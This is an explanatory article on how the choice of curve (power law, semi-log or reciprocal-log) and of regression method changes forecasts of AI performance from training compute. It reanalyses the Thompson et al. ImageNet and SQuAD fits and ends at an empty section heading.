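# Exponential or polynomial? How the choice of curve, and of mean or frontier regression, changes forecasts of AI performance from compute

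## What does it mean to fit AI performance against compute?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, so forecasters use compute to predict performance. They plot past models' scores on a standard test against their training compute, fit a curve to the points, and extend it beyond the largest model so far. They can then use the curve to estimate the score that a given amount of compute should produce, or the compute that a given score should require.

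Fitting a curve to AI performance against compute involves two choices. The first is the curve's shape, which matters because two curves can fit the same data about equally well but give very different forecasts beyond it. The second is whether the curve should follow the average model at each level of compute or only the best ones. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) compared the options for both choices, using published models from across deep learning, the branch of AI built on many-layered neural networks. A 2022 revision added more data.

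### Counting the arithmetic

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the usual definition of training compute, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes to train the final version of a system. Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps public databases on AI models. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip makers rate their hardware in FLOP/s, which is the number of operations per second rather than the total.

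For a neural network the count follows from how training works. The network holds a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. When a training example passes through, each parameter costs roughly one multiplication and one addition, so two FLOP. A backward pass then works out how to adjust every parameter, at about twice the cost of the forward pass. That makes six FLOP per parameter per example, and for language models Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the common shortcut

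C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training, counting repeats. A model with 10 billion parameters that reads a trillion tokens once takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware used. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, the equivalent of one V100 chip working for 2,500 days. A V100 can do at most 125 trillion operations per second, but chips in large training runs spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumes that these chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. It prefers to count operations where it can, because estimating from hardware usually requires a guess about how close the chips came to their peak.

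In a worked example, Epoch AI calculates that training the original transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Grok 4's training run, the largest for which Epoch AI lists a figure, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 70 million times as much. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

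### Error, performance and logarithmic axes

The vertical axis shows a model's score on a benchmark. ImageNet, the benchmark with the best data in the Thompson study, is a collection of about 1.5 million photographs, each with a label from a list of 1,000 classes. A model ranks the possible labels for each test image, and its top-1 error rate is the share of images for which its top-ranked label is wrong. When Thompson and colleagues revised their study, the best model had an error rate of 9%.

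The study defines performance as 1 divided by the error rate, so an error of 10% is a performance of 10, and an error of 5% is a performance of 20. Halving the error rate doubles performance, even when the gain in accuracy is small, as in a rise from 90% to 95% or from 98% to 99%. For benchmarks without a plain error rate, such as translation, the study treats the shortfall from a perfect score as the error.

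The compute figures above are too far apart to show clearly on an ordinary axis. If one metre of paper ran from zero to Grok 4, a model with 10²⁴ FLOP would sit two millimetres from the left edge, and the 2017 transformer would be almost exactly on the edge. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so every tenfold increase takes up the same space. Analysts often plot the error rate on a logarithmic axis too, so that a fall from 40% to 20% covers the same distance as a fall from 4% to 2%. It then makes no difference whether they plot error or performance, measured as 1/error, because the two logarithms differ only in sign. The choice between a logarithmic and an ordinary vertical axis matters more, because a straight line on one is a curve on the other, so choosing the axis for a straight-line fit also chooses the curve.

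### What the line estimates

The standard tool for drawing the line is least-squares regression. Let x be the logarithm (base 10) of a model's compute and y the logarithm of its error rate. The line is y = a + bx, and the method picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical gaps between points and line,

Σ (yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)²

as small as possible. Squaring the gaps pulls the line to the average. If twenty models had exactly the same compute, the single value with the smallest squared gaps to their twenty results would be the mean of those results. The fitted line therefore estimates the average outcome at each level of compute, on the assumption that those averages really do lie along a straight line. Because y is a logarithm here, the average is a geometric one: two models with errors of 10% and 40% average out at 20%, where ordinary averaging would give 25%. Good models lie below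 this line of average error and poor ones above it, and a forecaster who wants to know what the best teams can reach needs a different regression.

R² measures how closely the points keep to the line. It compares the scatter around the line with the scatter around the overall mean:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the line's value for model i and ȳ is the mean of all the y values. An R² of 1 puts every point on the line. An R² of 0 means that compute is no help, and one might as well guess the overall mean for every model. At 0.6, the line accounts for 60% of the variance in y, and the rest comes from everything else that differs between models, measurement error included.

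Extending the fitted line beyond existing models assumes that the relationship keeps its form, and a high R² doesn't guarantee that it will. Extrapolation also magnifies small errors in the fit, especially when the forecaster uses the line to estimate the compute needed for a target error rate. With an invented slope of b = −0.2, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.2, or about 0.63, and halving the error takes 2^(1/0.2) = 32 times the compute. Going from 8% error to 1% is three halvings, so it takes 32³, or about 33,000, times the compute. With a slope of −0.15, which could be hard to distinguish from −0.2 on a plot of scattered points, the same improvement takes about a million times the compute.

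Researchers can partly test how far a curve can safely be extended by holding out the largest models and predicting their performance from the smaller ones. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) used fits to small training runs to predict the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger, to within three percentage points on average. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested longer extrapolations and found that forecasts were reliable only if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Both results come from fairly controlled sets of language models. Thompson and colleagues used a more mixed collection of models and aimed for more distant targets. The best ImageNet model had 9% error, and they asked what it would take to reach 5% and 1%.

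Predicting a date requires more than a fitted curve. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, points out that a dated forecast needs a well-defined target, a variable for tracking progress, and a rule for deciding when the target has been reached. If the variable is compute, the forecast also needs a prediction of how fast compute will grow.

### Who uses these fits

AI developers use these fits to plan. A large training run is expensive, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) addresses the need to predict a model's final ability after using only a fraction of the compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the accuracy a developer can realistically reach with a given budget, so the best results matter more to it than the average. Forecasters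 outside the companies use similar fits to study scenarios. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relates training compute to the length of the tasks that models can complete, to estimate what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Thompson and colleagues converted their compute projections into dollars and carbon emissions as a warning. They did not expect anyone to pay such bills, but wanted to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become. Epoch AI uses the curve in reverse, to infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores when the developer doesn't disclose it. It advises leaving those inferred values out of any study of compute and benchmarks, because the analyst would be fitting a curve to the output of another curve.

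### The data in the Thompson study

Thompson and colleagues searched 1,058 papers by hand for scores and compute for the 2020 version, and 1,527 for the revision. The first version reported on five areas: image classification, object detection, question answering, named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text) and machine translation. For the revision, they gathered papers in nine areas but used only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers. This excluded generative models of language and audio, so the direct predecessors of today's chatbots are largely missing from the data.

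A bigger limit was that few authors had written down how much compute they used. The 2022 collection contains 785 models. The researchers could work out at least one measure of compute for 194 of them, about a quarter. These are the counts for the benchmarks they judged to have enough data to analyse:

| Benchmark | Task | Papers | Models | With network operations | With hardware burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
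| ImageNet | Image classification | 309 | 208 | 80 | 36 |
| MS COCO | Object detection | 277 | 116 | 7 | 13 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Question answering | 147 | 41 | 0 | 12 |
| CoNLL 2003 | Named-entity recognition | 247 | 54 | 0 | 12 |
| WMT 2014 | English–French translation | 96 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| WMT 2014 | English–German translation | 127 | 55 | 0 | 12 |
| Total, with six others | | 1,527 | 785 | 91 | 114 |

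Only ImageNet has a sizable sample, and it consists of the 80 models whose researchers published the details. Researchers who care about efficiency probably publish them more often, so the 80 models may not be typical of the field.

The last two columns are the study's two measures of compute. Network operations is a count of the arithmetic itself:

epochs × FLOP per pass × passes per epoch

where an epoch is one trip through the training data. Hardware burden is the capacity of the machines over the time they ran:

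processors × computation rate × time

Both measures add up pre-training, main training and fine-tuning. In place of the first measure, the 2020 version counted only the operations in a single pass through the network. That count reflects the size of the network but not how long its developers trained it, so the ImageNet numbers from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Hardware burden is the noisier measure because it records the computation the chips could have done rather than what they did. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50%, but it varies with the hardware and the programmers' skill. If utilisation were constant, all points would shift sideways by the same distance on a logarithmic axis and the slope would not change. Papers also tend to give only rough training times and often leave out the numerical precision, which affects how fast a chip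 runs. Random error of this sort in the horizontal variable tends to flatten a least-squares line, which makes every target appear to need more compute.

For ImageNet, eleven models had figures for both network operations and hardware burden. The researchers regressed one on the other and used the resulting formula to estimate the hardware burden of models that had only network operations. Roughly two thirds of the 104 models in their ImageNet hardware-burden analysis have values estimated this way. They applied the same formula to object detection, where no model had both figures.

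Missing compute data is, if anything, a worse problem now. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. In a sample of 62 models, Costa found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026. Outsiders' estimates can also be very uncertain. Epoch AI gives those in its least certain category, which includes GPT-4, a margin of error of a factor of 31 in either direction.

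## What do "polynomial" and "exponential" mean here?

In this literature, "polynomial" and "exponential" describe how fast the required compute grows as models get better. If the relationship is polynomial, compute grows as a fixed power of performance. If it is exponential, performance is in the exponent, so each equal step up in performance multiplies the compute by the same factor. Exponential requirements therefore make further progress harder, even though "exponential progress" usually means rapid improvement.

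Thompson and colleagues use one equation for the polynomial case but two for the exponential one. Of those two, one gives far more optimistic forecasts than the polynomial and the other gives far more pessimistic ones.

### Three curves and what it costs to halve the error

Let e be the error rate as a fraction, so that 5% is 0.05, and let C be compute. Logarithms are to base 10. The values of the constants a and b differ between equations.

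The power-law form is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

log e = a − b × log C

Solving for compute gives

C = k × (1/e)^α, where α = 1/b and k = 10^(a/b)

Since performance is 1/e, compute is proportional to performance raised to the power α. This is the "polynomial" form, although α doesn't have to be a whole number as it would in a true polynomial. Halving the error doubles 1/e and multiplies compute by 2^α, whatever the starting error. Going from 40% to 20% therefore increases compute by the same factor as going from 2% to 1%.

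In the 2020 version of the study, the ImageNet slope was 0.11, which makes α about 9, and 2^9 is 512. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) therefore estimated that halving the error would take more than 500 times the compute. They also reported that NASNet-A, an image model from 2018, had half the error rate of AlexNet, the 2012 model that made deep learning famous, and used more than 1,000 times as much compute.

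The 2022 revision has these exponents. The last column is 2^α:

| Benchmark | Compute measure | α | 95% interval for α | Compute factor to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Network operations | 12.1 | 10.6–14.1 | 4,400 |
| ImageNet | Hardware burden | 10.8 | 9.5–12.3 | 1,800 |
| MS COCO | Hardware burden | 16.0 | 13.0–21.3 | 66,000 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Hardware burden | 10.5 | 8.3–14.3 | 1,400 |
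| CoNLL 2003 | Hardware burden | 37.2 | 20.4–200 | 160 billion |

The intervals for α translate into wide ranges of compute. For ImageNet network operations, the interval runs from about 1,500 to 17,500 times the compute per halving. For CoNLL, the named-entity benchmark, it runs from about a million to 10^60 times, a result Thompson and colleagues call preliminary. Rounding also changes the ImageNet estimate, because in their main text they round the slope to 0.08, which gives α = 12.5 and a factor of more than 5,000, while their table implies 4,400.

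The semi-log form keeps the logarithm on compute but not on error:

e = a − b × log C

C = 10^((a − e)/b)

Every tenfold increase in compute now removes the same number of percentage points. Halving an error of e means removing e/2, which multiplies compute by 10^(e/(2b)). Each further halving removes half as many points as the one before, so its factor is the square root of the previous factor. The line reaches zero error at log C = a/b and predicts negative error rates beyond that, so it can only be right over a limited range.

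The reciprocal-log form puts 1/e on the left:

1/e = a + b × log C

C = 10^((1/e − a)/b)

Here every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, b, to performance. Halving an error of e raises performance from 1/e to 2/e, which requires 10^(1/(b × e)) times as much compute. Each further halving multiplies the compute needed by the square of the previous factor, and the error never reaches zero.

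An invented example shows how quickly the three part company. Suppose that each curve passes through 20% error at one unit of compute and 10% error at 1,000 units. The table gives the compute that each curve then requires:

| Error | Semi-log | Power law | Reciprocal-log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 32,000 | 10^6 | 10^9 |
| 2.5% | 180,000 | 10^9 | 10^21 |
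| 1.25% | 420,000 | 10^12 | 10^45 |

The semi-log curve would reach zero error at a million units. Between the two shared points, however, the curves differ by less than two percentage points of error. Real models scatter much more than that. In the 2020 ImageNet data, the typical gap between a model and the semi-log line was about 7 points.

The curves can also be compared by treating each one as a power law whose exponent can change with the error. For a small improvement at error e, the local exponent is 2.3 × e/b on the semi-log curve and 2.3/(b × e) on the reciprocal-log curve, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. A forecaster who fits a power law assumes that the exponent stays constant. In the example, the local exponents at 10% error are about 7 for the semi-log curve, 10 for the power law and 14 for the reciprocal-log curve. At 1.25% error, they are about 0.9, 10 and 110.

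Both of the other forms can arguably be called "exponential". On the reciprocal-log curve, compute is exponential in 1/error, which is how Thompson and colleagues define performance. On the semi-log curve, compute is exponential in accuracy, or 1 − e, which is what many other people mean by performance. But accuracy can't rise above 100%, and the semi-log curve reaches that limit with a finite amount of compute. Because 1/error has no upper limit, the compute required on the reciprocal-log curve grows without bound as error approaches zero.

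### The ImageNet comparison uses the semi-log form

In the supplement to the 2020 version, Thompson and colleagues fitted 51 ImageNet models in two ways. They labelled one fit exponential:

error = 0.31 − 0.06 × log C

and the other polynomial:

log(error) = −0.51 − 0.11 × log C

C is the computation in a single pass through the network, relative to AlexNet. At AlexNet's own level C is 1 and its logarithm is zero, and both equations give an error of 31%. The "exponential" equation has the plain error rate on the left, which makes it the semi-log form. Putting larger values of C into both equations gives these error rates:

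| Compute relative to AlexNet | "Exponential" (semi-log) | "Polynomial" (power law) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | 25% | 24% |
| 100 | 19% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | Below zero | 7% |

The two curves give almost the same error up to 1,000 times AlexNet's compute per pass. Beyond that, the semi-log line falls below the other and reaches zero error when log C is 0.31/0.06, or about 5.2, which is roughly 150,000 times AlexNet's compute. Because the published slope is rounded to two decimal places, the zero point could be anywhere between 10^4.8 and 10^5.6 times AlexNet's compute.

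Reaching an error of 5% takes about 22,000 times AlexNet's compute under the semi-log equation and about 15 million times under the power law. Reaching 1% takes 100,000 times under the semi-log equation and about 35 trillion times under the power law. The semi-log curve, which is the one labelled exponential, is therefore much more optimistic. Halving the error from 2% to 1% takes only about one and a half times the compute on that curve, compared with about 500 times on the power law.

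The 2022 revision repeats the comparison with 80 models and with network operations over the whole of training. Thompson and colleagues describe the alternative as one in which "computation scales exponentially with performance", but the equation is again semi-log:

error = 0.231 − 0.033 × log C

This line reaches zero error at 10^7 times AlexNet's network operations. An error of 1% takes about 5 million times AlexNet's operations on the line, and about 5 × 10^16 times on the corresponding power law. With performance defined as 1/error, the text describes the reciprocal-log form, not the form in the table.

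### The 2020 projections use the reciprocal-log form

The same label leads to a very different curve when the 2020 paper turns to the future. Thompson and colleagues projected the compute needed for ImageNet errors of 5% and 1% under a polynomial and an exponential model:

| Target error on ImageNet | Polynomial (gigaflops) | Exponential (gigaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| 1% | 10^28 | 10^120 |

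A semi-log curve can't go from 10^27 at 5% error to a figure like 10^120 at 1%. The likely source is another table in the supplement, which contains "exponential" fits to hardware burden rather than to operations per pass. The ImageNet column has a constant of −4.15 and a slope of 0.87, under the heading "Error rate".

That heading appears to be a mistake. The slope is positive for all five benchmarks in the table, so if the fitted variable were the error rate, more compute would make every model worse. The values are also too large for error rates. At a hardware burden of 10^14 gigaflops, the ImageNet equation gives −4.15 + 0.87 × 14, or about 8.0, which would be an error rate of 800%. Read as 1/error, it gives an error of 12.4%, which is realistic for the period. Synced (2020), an AI news site that covered the paper, put the best ImageNet systems at about 11.5%. The companion table of polynomial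 fits is headed "1 / Error rate", but all its slopes are negative, as they should be for the logarithm of the error. The two headings seem to have been swapped.

With the heading corrected, the equation is

1/error = −4.15 + 0.87 × log(hardware burden)

At 5% error, 1/error is 20. Solving for the logarithm of hardware burden gives

(20 + 4.15)/0.87 = 27.8

At 1% error, 1/error is 100, and the same step gives

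(100 + 4.15)/0.87 = 119.7

The results, 10^27.8 and 10^119.7 gigaflops, are close to the published 10^27 and 10^120. Rounding can explain the difference. If the slope before rounding was 0.867, the exponents are 27.9 and 120.1, and dropping the decimals gives 27 and 120. The paper doesn't print this equation beside its projections, so the match is a reconstruction from its coefficients, but the semi-log alternative gives values far from the published ones.

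The polynomial column follows from the companion table in the same way. Its ImageNet equation is

log(error) = 0.10 − 0.07 × log(hardware burden)

Taken at face value, this gives 10^20 gigaflops for 5% error and 10^30 for 1%, somewhat above the published figures. But 0.07 has only one significant digit. A slope of 0.073 gives 10^19.2 and 10^28.8, which match the published 10^19 and 10^28 if the decimals in the exponents are dropped. That slope also fits the main text's statements that the scaling exponent for hardware burden is about 14 and that getting from the best error of the day to 5% would take 10^5 times more computing. The 0.003 difference in slope changes the computing needed for 1% error by a factor of about 17.

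The large gap between the columns comes from the last step, from 5% error to 1%, which multiplies performance by five. On the power law, this requires 5^α times as much compute, or roughly 10^9 to 10^10 times. On the reciprocal-log curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.87 to 1/error. The last step adds 80, so it requires 80/0.87, or about 92, further powers of ten.

These numbers are on a different scale from those in the ImageNet comparison. The comparison measures the arithmetic of a single pass relative to AlexNet, for 51 models. The projections measure the hardware burden of a whole training run in gigaflops, and the ImageNet fit behind them has only 13 models. The gap between the semi-log line's zero point at 10^5.2 and the 10^27 in the projections therefore doesn't mean that the two exponential forms differ by 22 powers of ten. Each exponential curve can, however, be compared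 with the power law fitted to the same data. At low error rates, the semi-log curve requires much less compute than its power law, and the reciprocal-log curve requires much more.

The paper calls the polynomial the "more-optimistic model". That is true of the two columns in the projections, but in the supplement's two ImageNet equations the polynomial is the pessimistic one. A reader who takes the polynomial column as a best case and the exponential column as a worst case will miss that the paper also fitted a third curve, well below both. The R² that the paper reports for the semi-log fit is not evidence for or against the curve behind 10^120.

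### Gigaflops, dollars and a looser "exponential"

A gigaflop in the 2020 projections is a total of a billion operations, not a speed. This is clear from the IEEE Spectrum article, where Thompson and colleagues give the requirement for 5% error as 10^19 billion floating-point operations, or 10^28 FLOP. They put the cost of such a training run at $100 billion.

News coverage used "exponential" in a third sense, the everyday one of "very fast". Synced reported that training a model to 1% error would cost over $100 quintillion, and described costs as "exponentially mounting". But the dollar figure comes from the polynomial column, where costs rise very fast because the power law has an exponent of 14. The power law requires 10^9 times as much compute for 1% error as for 5%, so the cost rises from $100 billion to $100 quintillion, or $10^20. At the same price per operation, the exponential column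 would come to about $10^112.

### The 2022 projections

The revision kept the paper's title, and readers have confused the two versions. In the Alignment Forum discussion *[Preprint] The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, one commenter asked whether the writer Gwern had criticised the paper without reading it. Gwern replied that the criticism was of the first version and dated from July 2020, while the commenter was looking at the version posted on 27 July 2022.

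For anyone quoting the projections, the main trap is the change of unit. The 2022 table is in flops, meaning single operations, where the 2020 one was in gigaflops. These are the new figures for ImageNet and for SQuAD 1.1, the question-answering benchmark:

| Benchmark | Error | Polynomial (flops) | Exponential (flops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9% (best at the time) | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| ImageNet | 5% | 10^26 | 10^30 |
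| ImageNet | 1% | 10^33 | 10^92 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 9.4% (best at the time) | 10^22 | 10^22 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2% | 10^29 | 10^51 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 1% | 10^32 | 10^88 |

At the error rates that models had already reached, the two columns are within a factor of about ten of each other. At 5% error on ImageNet they differ by a factor of 10^4, and at 1% by a factor of 10^59. Grok 4's training run used more compute than the polynomial figure for 5% error, but the exponential figure is about 2,000 times the compute of that run. Thompson and colleagues estimate that reaching 5% would cost $10^9 on the polynomial and $10^14 on the exponential. For 1%, their estimates are $10^16 and $10^75.

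The polynomial column can be checked directly, because the revision includes the coefficients. For ImageNet,

log(1/error) = −1.111 + 0.093 × log(hardware burden)

This gives 10^23.2 flops at 9% error, 10^25.9 at 5% and 10^33.5 at 1%, in line with the table. It also implies that getting from 9% to 5% takes about 560 times more compute, close to the 567 in the text.

There are no matching coefficients for the exponential column, but its values indicate that it is reciprocal-log. On a reciprocal-log curve, the power of ten of compute rises in a straight line with 1/error. For SQuAD, 1/error is 10.6 at the starting point, 50 at 2% error and 100 at 1%. From the start to 2%, 1/error rises by 39.4 and compute by 29 powers of ten, or 0.74 powers of ten per unit of 1/error. From 2% to 1%, 1/error rises by 50 and compute by 37 powers of ten, again 0.74 per unit.

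On a semi-log curve, each percentage point would take the same number of powers of ten. The fall from 9.4% to 2% covers 7.4 points and takes 29 powers of ten, so the fall from 2% to 1% would take about 4, rather than the 37 in the table.

CoNLL passes the same test, with compute rising by about 1.18 powers of ten per unit of 1/error on both stretches. ImageNet fits less closely. Its 5% and 1% figures imply 0.78 powers of ten per unit, and extending that line back to 9% error gives 10^23.1 flops, whereas the table lists 10^24. Rounding can just about explain the gap, since the table gives only whole powers of ten. The revision therefore uses "exponential" in the same two senses as the original, for a semi-log regression on ImageNet and for reciprocal-log projections.

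Once the 2020 figures are in flops as well, the two sets of ImageNet projections line up like this:

| Target error | Form | 2020 projection (flops) | 2022 projection (flops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Power law | 10^28 | 10^26 |
| 5% | Reciprocal-log | 10^36 | 10^30 |
| 1% | Power law | 10^37 | 10^33 |
| 1% | Reciprocal-log | 10^129 | 10^92 |

The power-law estimate for 5% error fell by a factor of about 100 in two years, although the printed figures went from 10^19 to 10^26, a ten-million-fold rise. The reciprocal-log estimate for 1% error fell by 37 powers of ten. That drop came from a fairly small change in the fitted line. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.87 to performance in the 2020 fit, and the 2022 projections imply that it adds about 1.3.

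## Which form fits better, and can R² tell?

Forecasts from the power law and the two exponential forms can differ by dozens of powers of ten, so it would help to know which form fits the existing data best. Thompson and colleagues judged the forms mainly by R², the share of variance that a regression accounts for. On ImageNet, the power law has a higher R² than the semi-log form in both versions of their study. But R² values aren't a fair comparison when the curves predict different variables, and comparing the curves on a common scale gives partly different results.

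### The published fits

The first two rows of this table compare the power law with the semi-log form. The other five, all from the 2020 version, use hardware burden and compare the power law with the reciprocal-log form.

| Data | Models | R², power law | R², semi-log | R², reciprocal-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, operations per pass (2020) | 51 | 0.43 | 0.36 | |
| ImageNet, network operations (2022) | 80 | 0.712 | 0.622 | |
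| ImageNet, hardware burden | 13 | 0.45 | | 0.48 |
| MS COCO, hardware burden | 33 | 0.29 | | 0.27 |
| SQuAD 1.1, hardware burden | 16 | 0.68 | | 0.76 |
| CoNLL 2003, hardware burden | 13 | 0.42 | | 0.41 |
| WMT 2014 English–French, hardware burden | 13 | 0.52 | | 0.49 |

The power law's R² is higher than the semi-log form's by 0.07 and 0.09. It is higher than the reciprocal-log form's on three benchmarks and lower on two, and only the gap on SQuAD is larger than 0.03.

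In 2020, Thompson and colleagues concluded that polynomial models explained the data best overall but that exponential ones were "also plausible". They published projections from both because the two had "roughly equivalent statistical fits — but quite different extrapolations". In the revision, they kept the power law as their "preferred form" for ImageNet because the semi-log regression had "less explanatory power".

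### Shares of different totals

R² is the share of variance that a regression explains in the variable it predicts. The power law explains 0.712 of the variance in log error, while the semi-log form explains 0.622 of the variance in the error rate itself. Because these are shares of different totals, the power law's higher R² doesn't necessarily mean that it fits better.

The choice of variable also changes how much each model affects the fit. Suppose that two weak models have errors of 40% and 39%, and two strong ones have errors of 10% and 9%. Both gaps are one percentage point in error. In log error, the gap between the strong models is about four times the gap between the weak ones, and in 1/error it is about seventeen times. A regression on 1/error therefore gives differences among strong models more weight, relative to differences among weak ones, than a regression on the error rate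 does.

In 1985 the statistician Tarald Kvålseth published a warning about R² that listed eight formulas for it. They agree for an ordinary straight-line fit but can disagree for a power law. *The Pitfalls of R-squared*, a guide to the kvr2 software package, which is based on that article, uses six of Kvålseth's data points, in which y is 15, 37, 52, 59, 83 and 92 as x goes from 1 to 6. A power law fitted on logarithmic axes has an R² of 0.982 if the analyst measures scatter in log y, and 0.978 if the analyst converts the predictions back to y. An ordinary straight line has an R² of 0.981, so the power law fits better than the line by the first measure and worse by the second.

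The differences can be much larger than that. Scott and Wild (1991), in *Transformations and R^2*, gave a real example of two models that were identical for all practical purposes but had very different R² values. The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* adds that taking the logarithm of the outcome usually raises R². If it did so on ImageNet, part of the power law's lead comes from the logarithm rather than from a better fit.

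### Putting the forms on one scale

The standard remedy is to compare likelihoods. If the scatter around a fitted line follows a normal distribution, the regression assigns a probability density to every possible result. The likelihood is the product of the densities of the observed results, and it is higher when the line is closer to the points.

Likelihoods also depend on the units of the fitted variable, but this can be corrected exactly. A density is a probability per unit of that variable, so a density per unit of log error must be converted before it can be compared with a density per unit of error. In *An Analysis of Transformations*, Box and Cox (1964) did this by multiplying each density by the Jacobian, the rate at which the transformed variable changes as the error changes. If e is the error, the size of that rate is 1/(e × ln 10) for the base-10 logarithm of error, where ln is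 the natural logarithm, and 1/e² for 1/error. Omitting this step was still common enough that Box and Cox listed it among the errors they were answering in *An Analysis of Transformations Revisited, Rebutted*.

After the conversion, the three log-likelihoods look alike. Let n be the number of models, G the geometric mean of their error rates, and s the residual standard error of each regression, which is the typical distance between a model and the line. Then

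semi-log: ln L = K − n × ln(s_error)

power law: ln L = K − n × ln(s_log10 × ln 10 × G)

reciprocal-log: ln L = K − n × ln(s_1/error × G²)

where K is the same constant in all three. Each expression in brackets is a typical miss in units of error, and the form with the smallest one has the highest likelihood. The open textbook Online Statistics Education presents the same correction as a rescaling by the geometric mean, because without it the residual variances are not comparable.

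The semi-log form and the power law tie when their brackets are equal:

s_error = s_log10 × ln 10 × G

The power law fits better if the geometric mean error is below the value that solves this equation, and the semi-log form fits better if it is above.

### What the corrected comparison gives

Thompson and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their regression tables contain almost all the information required for it. The results below are a new calculation from their rounded coefficients, not a fit to the original data.

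For the 80 ImageNet models of 2022, the residual standard errors are 0.025 for error and 0.051 for log error. The tie is therefore at

G = 0.025 / (0.051 × 2.303) = 0.213

The tables do not list the models' mean error, but it follows from the standard errors. In a straight-line regression with intercept a and slope b,

SE(a)² = s²/n + x̄² × SE(b)²

where x̄ is the average log compute. The intercept is the line's height at AlexNet's level of compute, and it becomes less certain the further the average model is from that level. The power-law regression has standard errors of 0.011 for the intercept and 0.006 for the slope, which puts x̄ at about 1.6. The average model thus used about 40 times as many operations as AlexNet. (A value of −1.6 would also solve the equation, but it would mean that the average model used far less compute than AlexNet.) A least-squares line always passes through the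 point of averages, so the mean log error is

−0.629 − 0.082 × 1.6 = −0.76

and the geometric mean error is about 17.4%. The semi-log regression gives an average error of about 18% by the same route.

The power law fits better because the mean, 17.4%, is below 21.3%, the value at which the two forms would tie. Rounding doesn't change this result, since it could put the tie anywhere from 20.7% to 21.9% and the mean from about 17% to 18%. A model's typical distance from the line is 2.0 percentage points for the power law and 2.5 for the semi-log form.

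The power-law regression has the higher log-likelihood, by 80 × ln(0.213/0.174), or about 16. Taken literally, this makes the observed results millions of times more probable under that regression. But the calculation treats the 80 models as independent, and image models often share designs and training methods. If the 80 models contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the advantage would be about 4, making the results roughly 55 times more probable.

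The power law probably also fits the 51 models from 2020 better, though less clearly. The two forms would fit equally well at a geometric mean error somewhere between 27% and 31%, and the actual error is between 23% and 30%. These ranges overlap, and the published figures have too few digits to narrow them.

For the reciprocal-log form, the relevant ImageNet data are the 13 models behind the 2020 projections. Here the tie with the power law is at

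G = (0.11 × 2.303) / 1.25 = 0.203

and the reciprocal-log form fits better if the mean is lower. The regression on 1/error puts the geometric mean error at about 20%, and the regression on log error puts it at about 21%. Rounding alone could move the tie from 19.3% to 21.3%, so there is no verdict. The log-likelihoods differ by about one unit at most. These are the two curves that put the compute for 1% error at 10^28 and 10^120 gigaflops, and the 13 models behind them can't tell them apart.

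On SQuAD, the correction reverses the ranking. The reciprocal-log form has the higher R², 0.76 against 0.68. But the two forms would tie at a geometric mean error of 12.2%, and the 16 models have a geometric mean of about 14.5%, so the power law has the higher likelihood, by about 3 units. Rounding changes the size of that lead but doesn't reverse it. The published log-error residuals for the other three benchmarks have only one significant digit, which is too coarse for this calculation.

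| Data | Geometric mean error | Typical miss, semi-log | Typical miss, power law | Typical miss, reciprocal-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 80 models (2022) | 17.4% | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | |
| ImageNet, 51 models (2020) | about 25% | 7 points | 6 points | |
| ImageNet, 13 models (2020) | about 20% | | 5.2 points | 5.3 points |
| SQuAD 1.1, 16 models (2020) | about 14.5% | | 3.7 points | 4.4 points |

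With the original data, an analyst could estimate the functional form instead of only comparing fixed ones. The manual for the statistics package Stata notes that Box and Cox's family of transformations contains several popular forms. A parameter called λ selects among them. Setting λ to 1 keeps the plain variable (the semi-log form), 0 takes its logarithm (the power law), and −1 takes its reciprocal (the reciprocal-log form). Box and Cox estimate λ from the data and put an interval around it. The 95% interval contains every value whose log-likelihood is within about 1.9 of the best. By that standard, the 80 ImageNet models rule out λ = 1 if they are independent, but the log-likelihood gap of one unit among the 13 models is too small to separate 0 from −1.

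### Scatter or curve?

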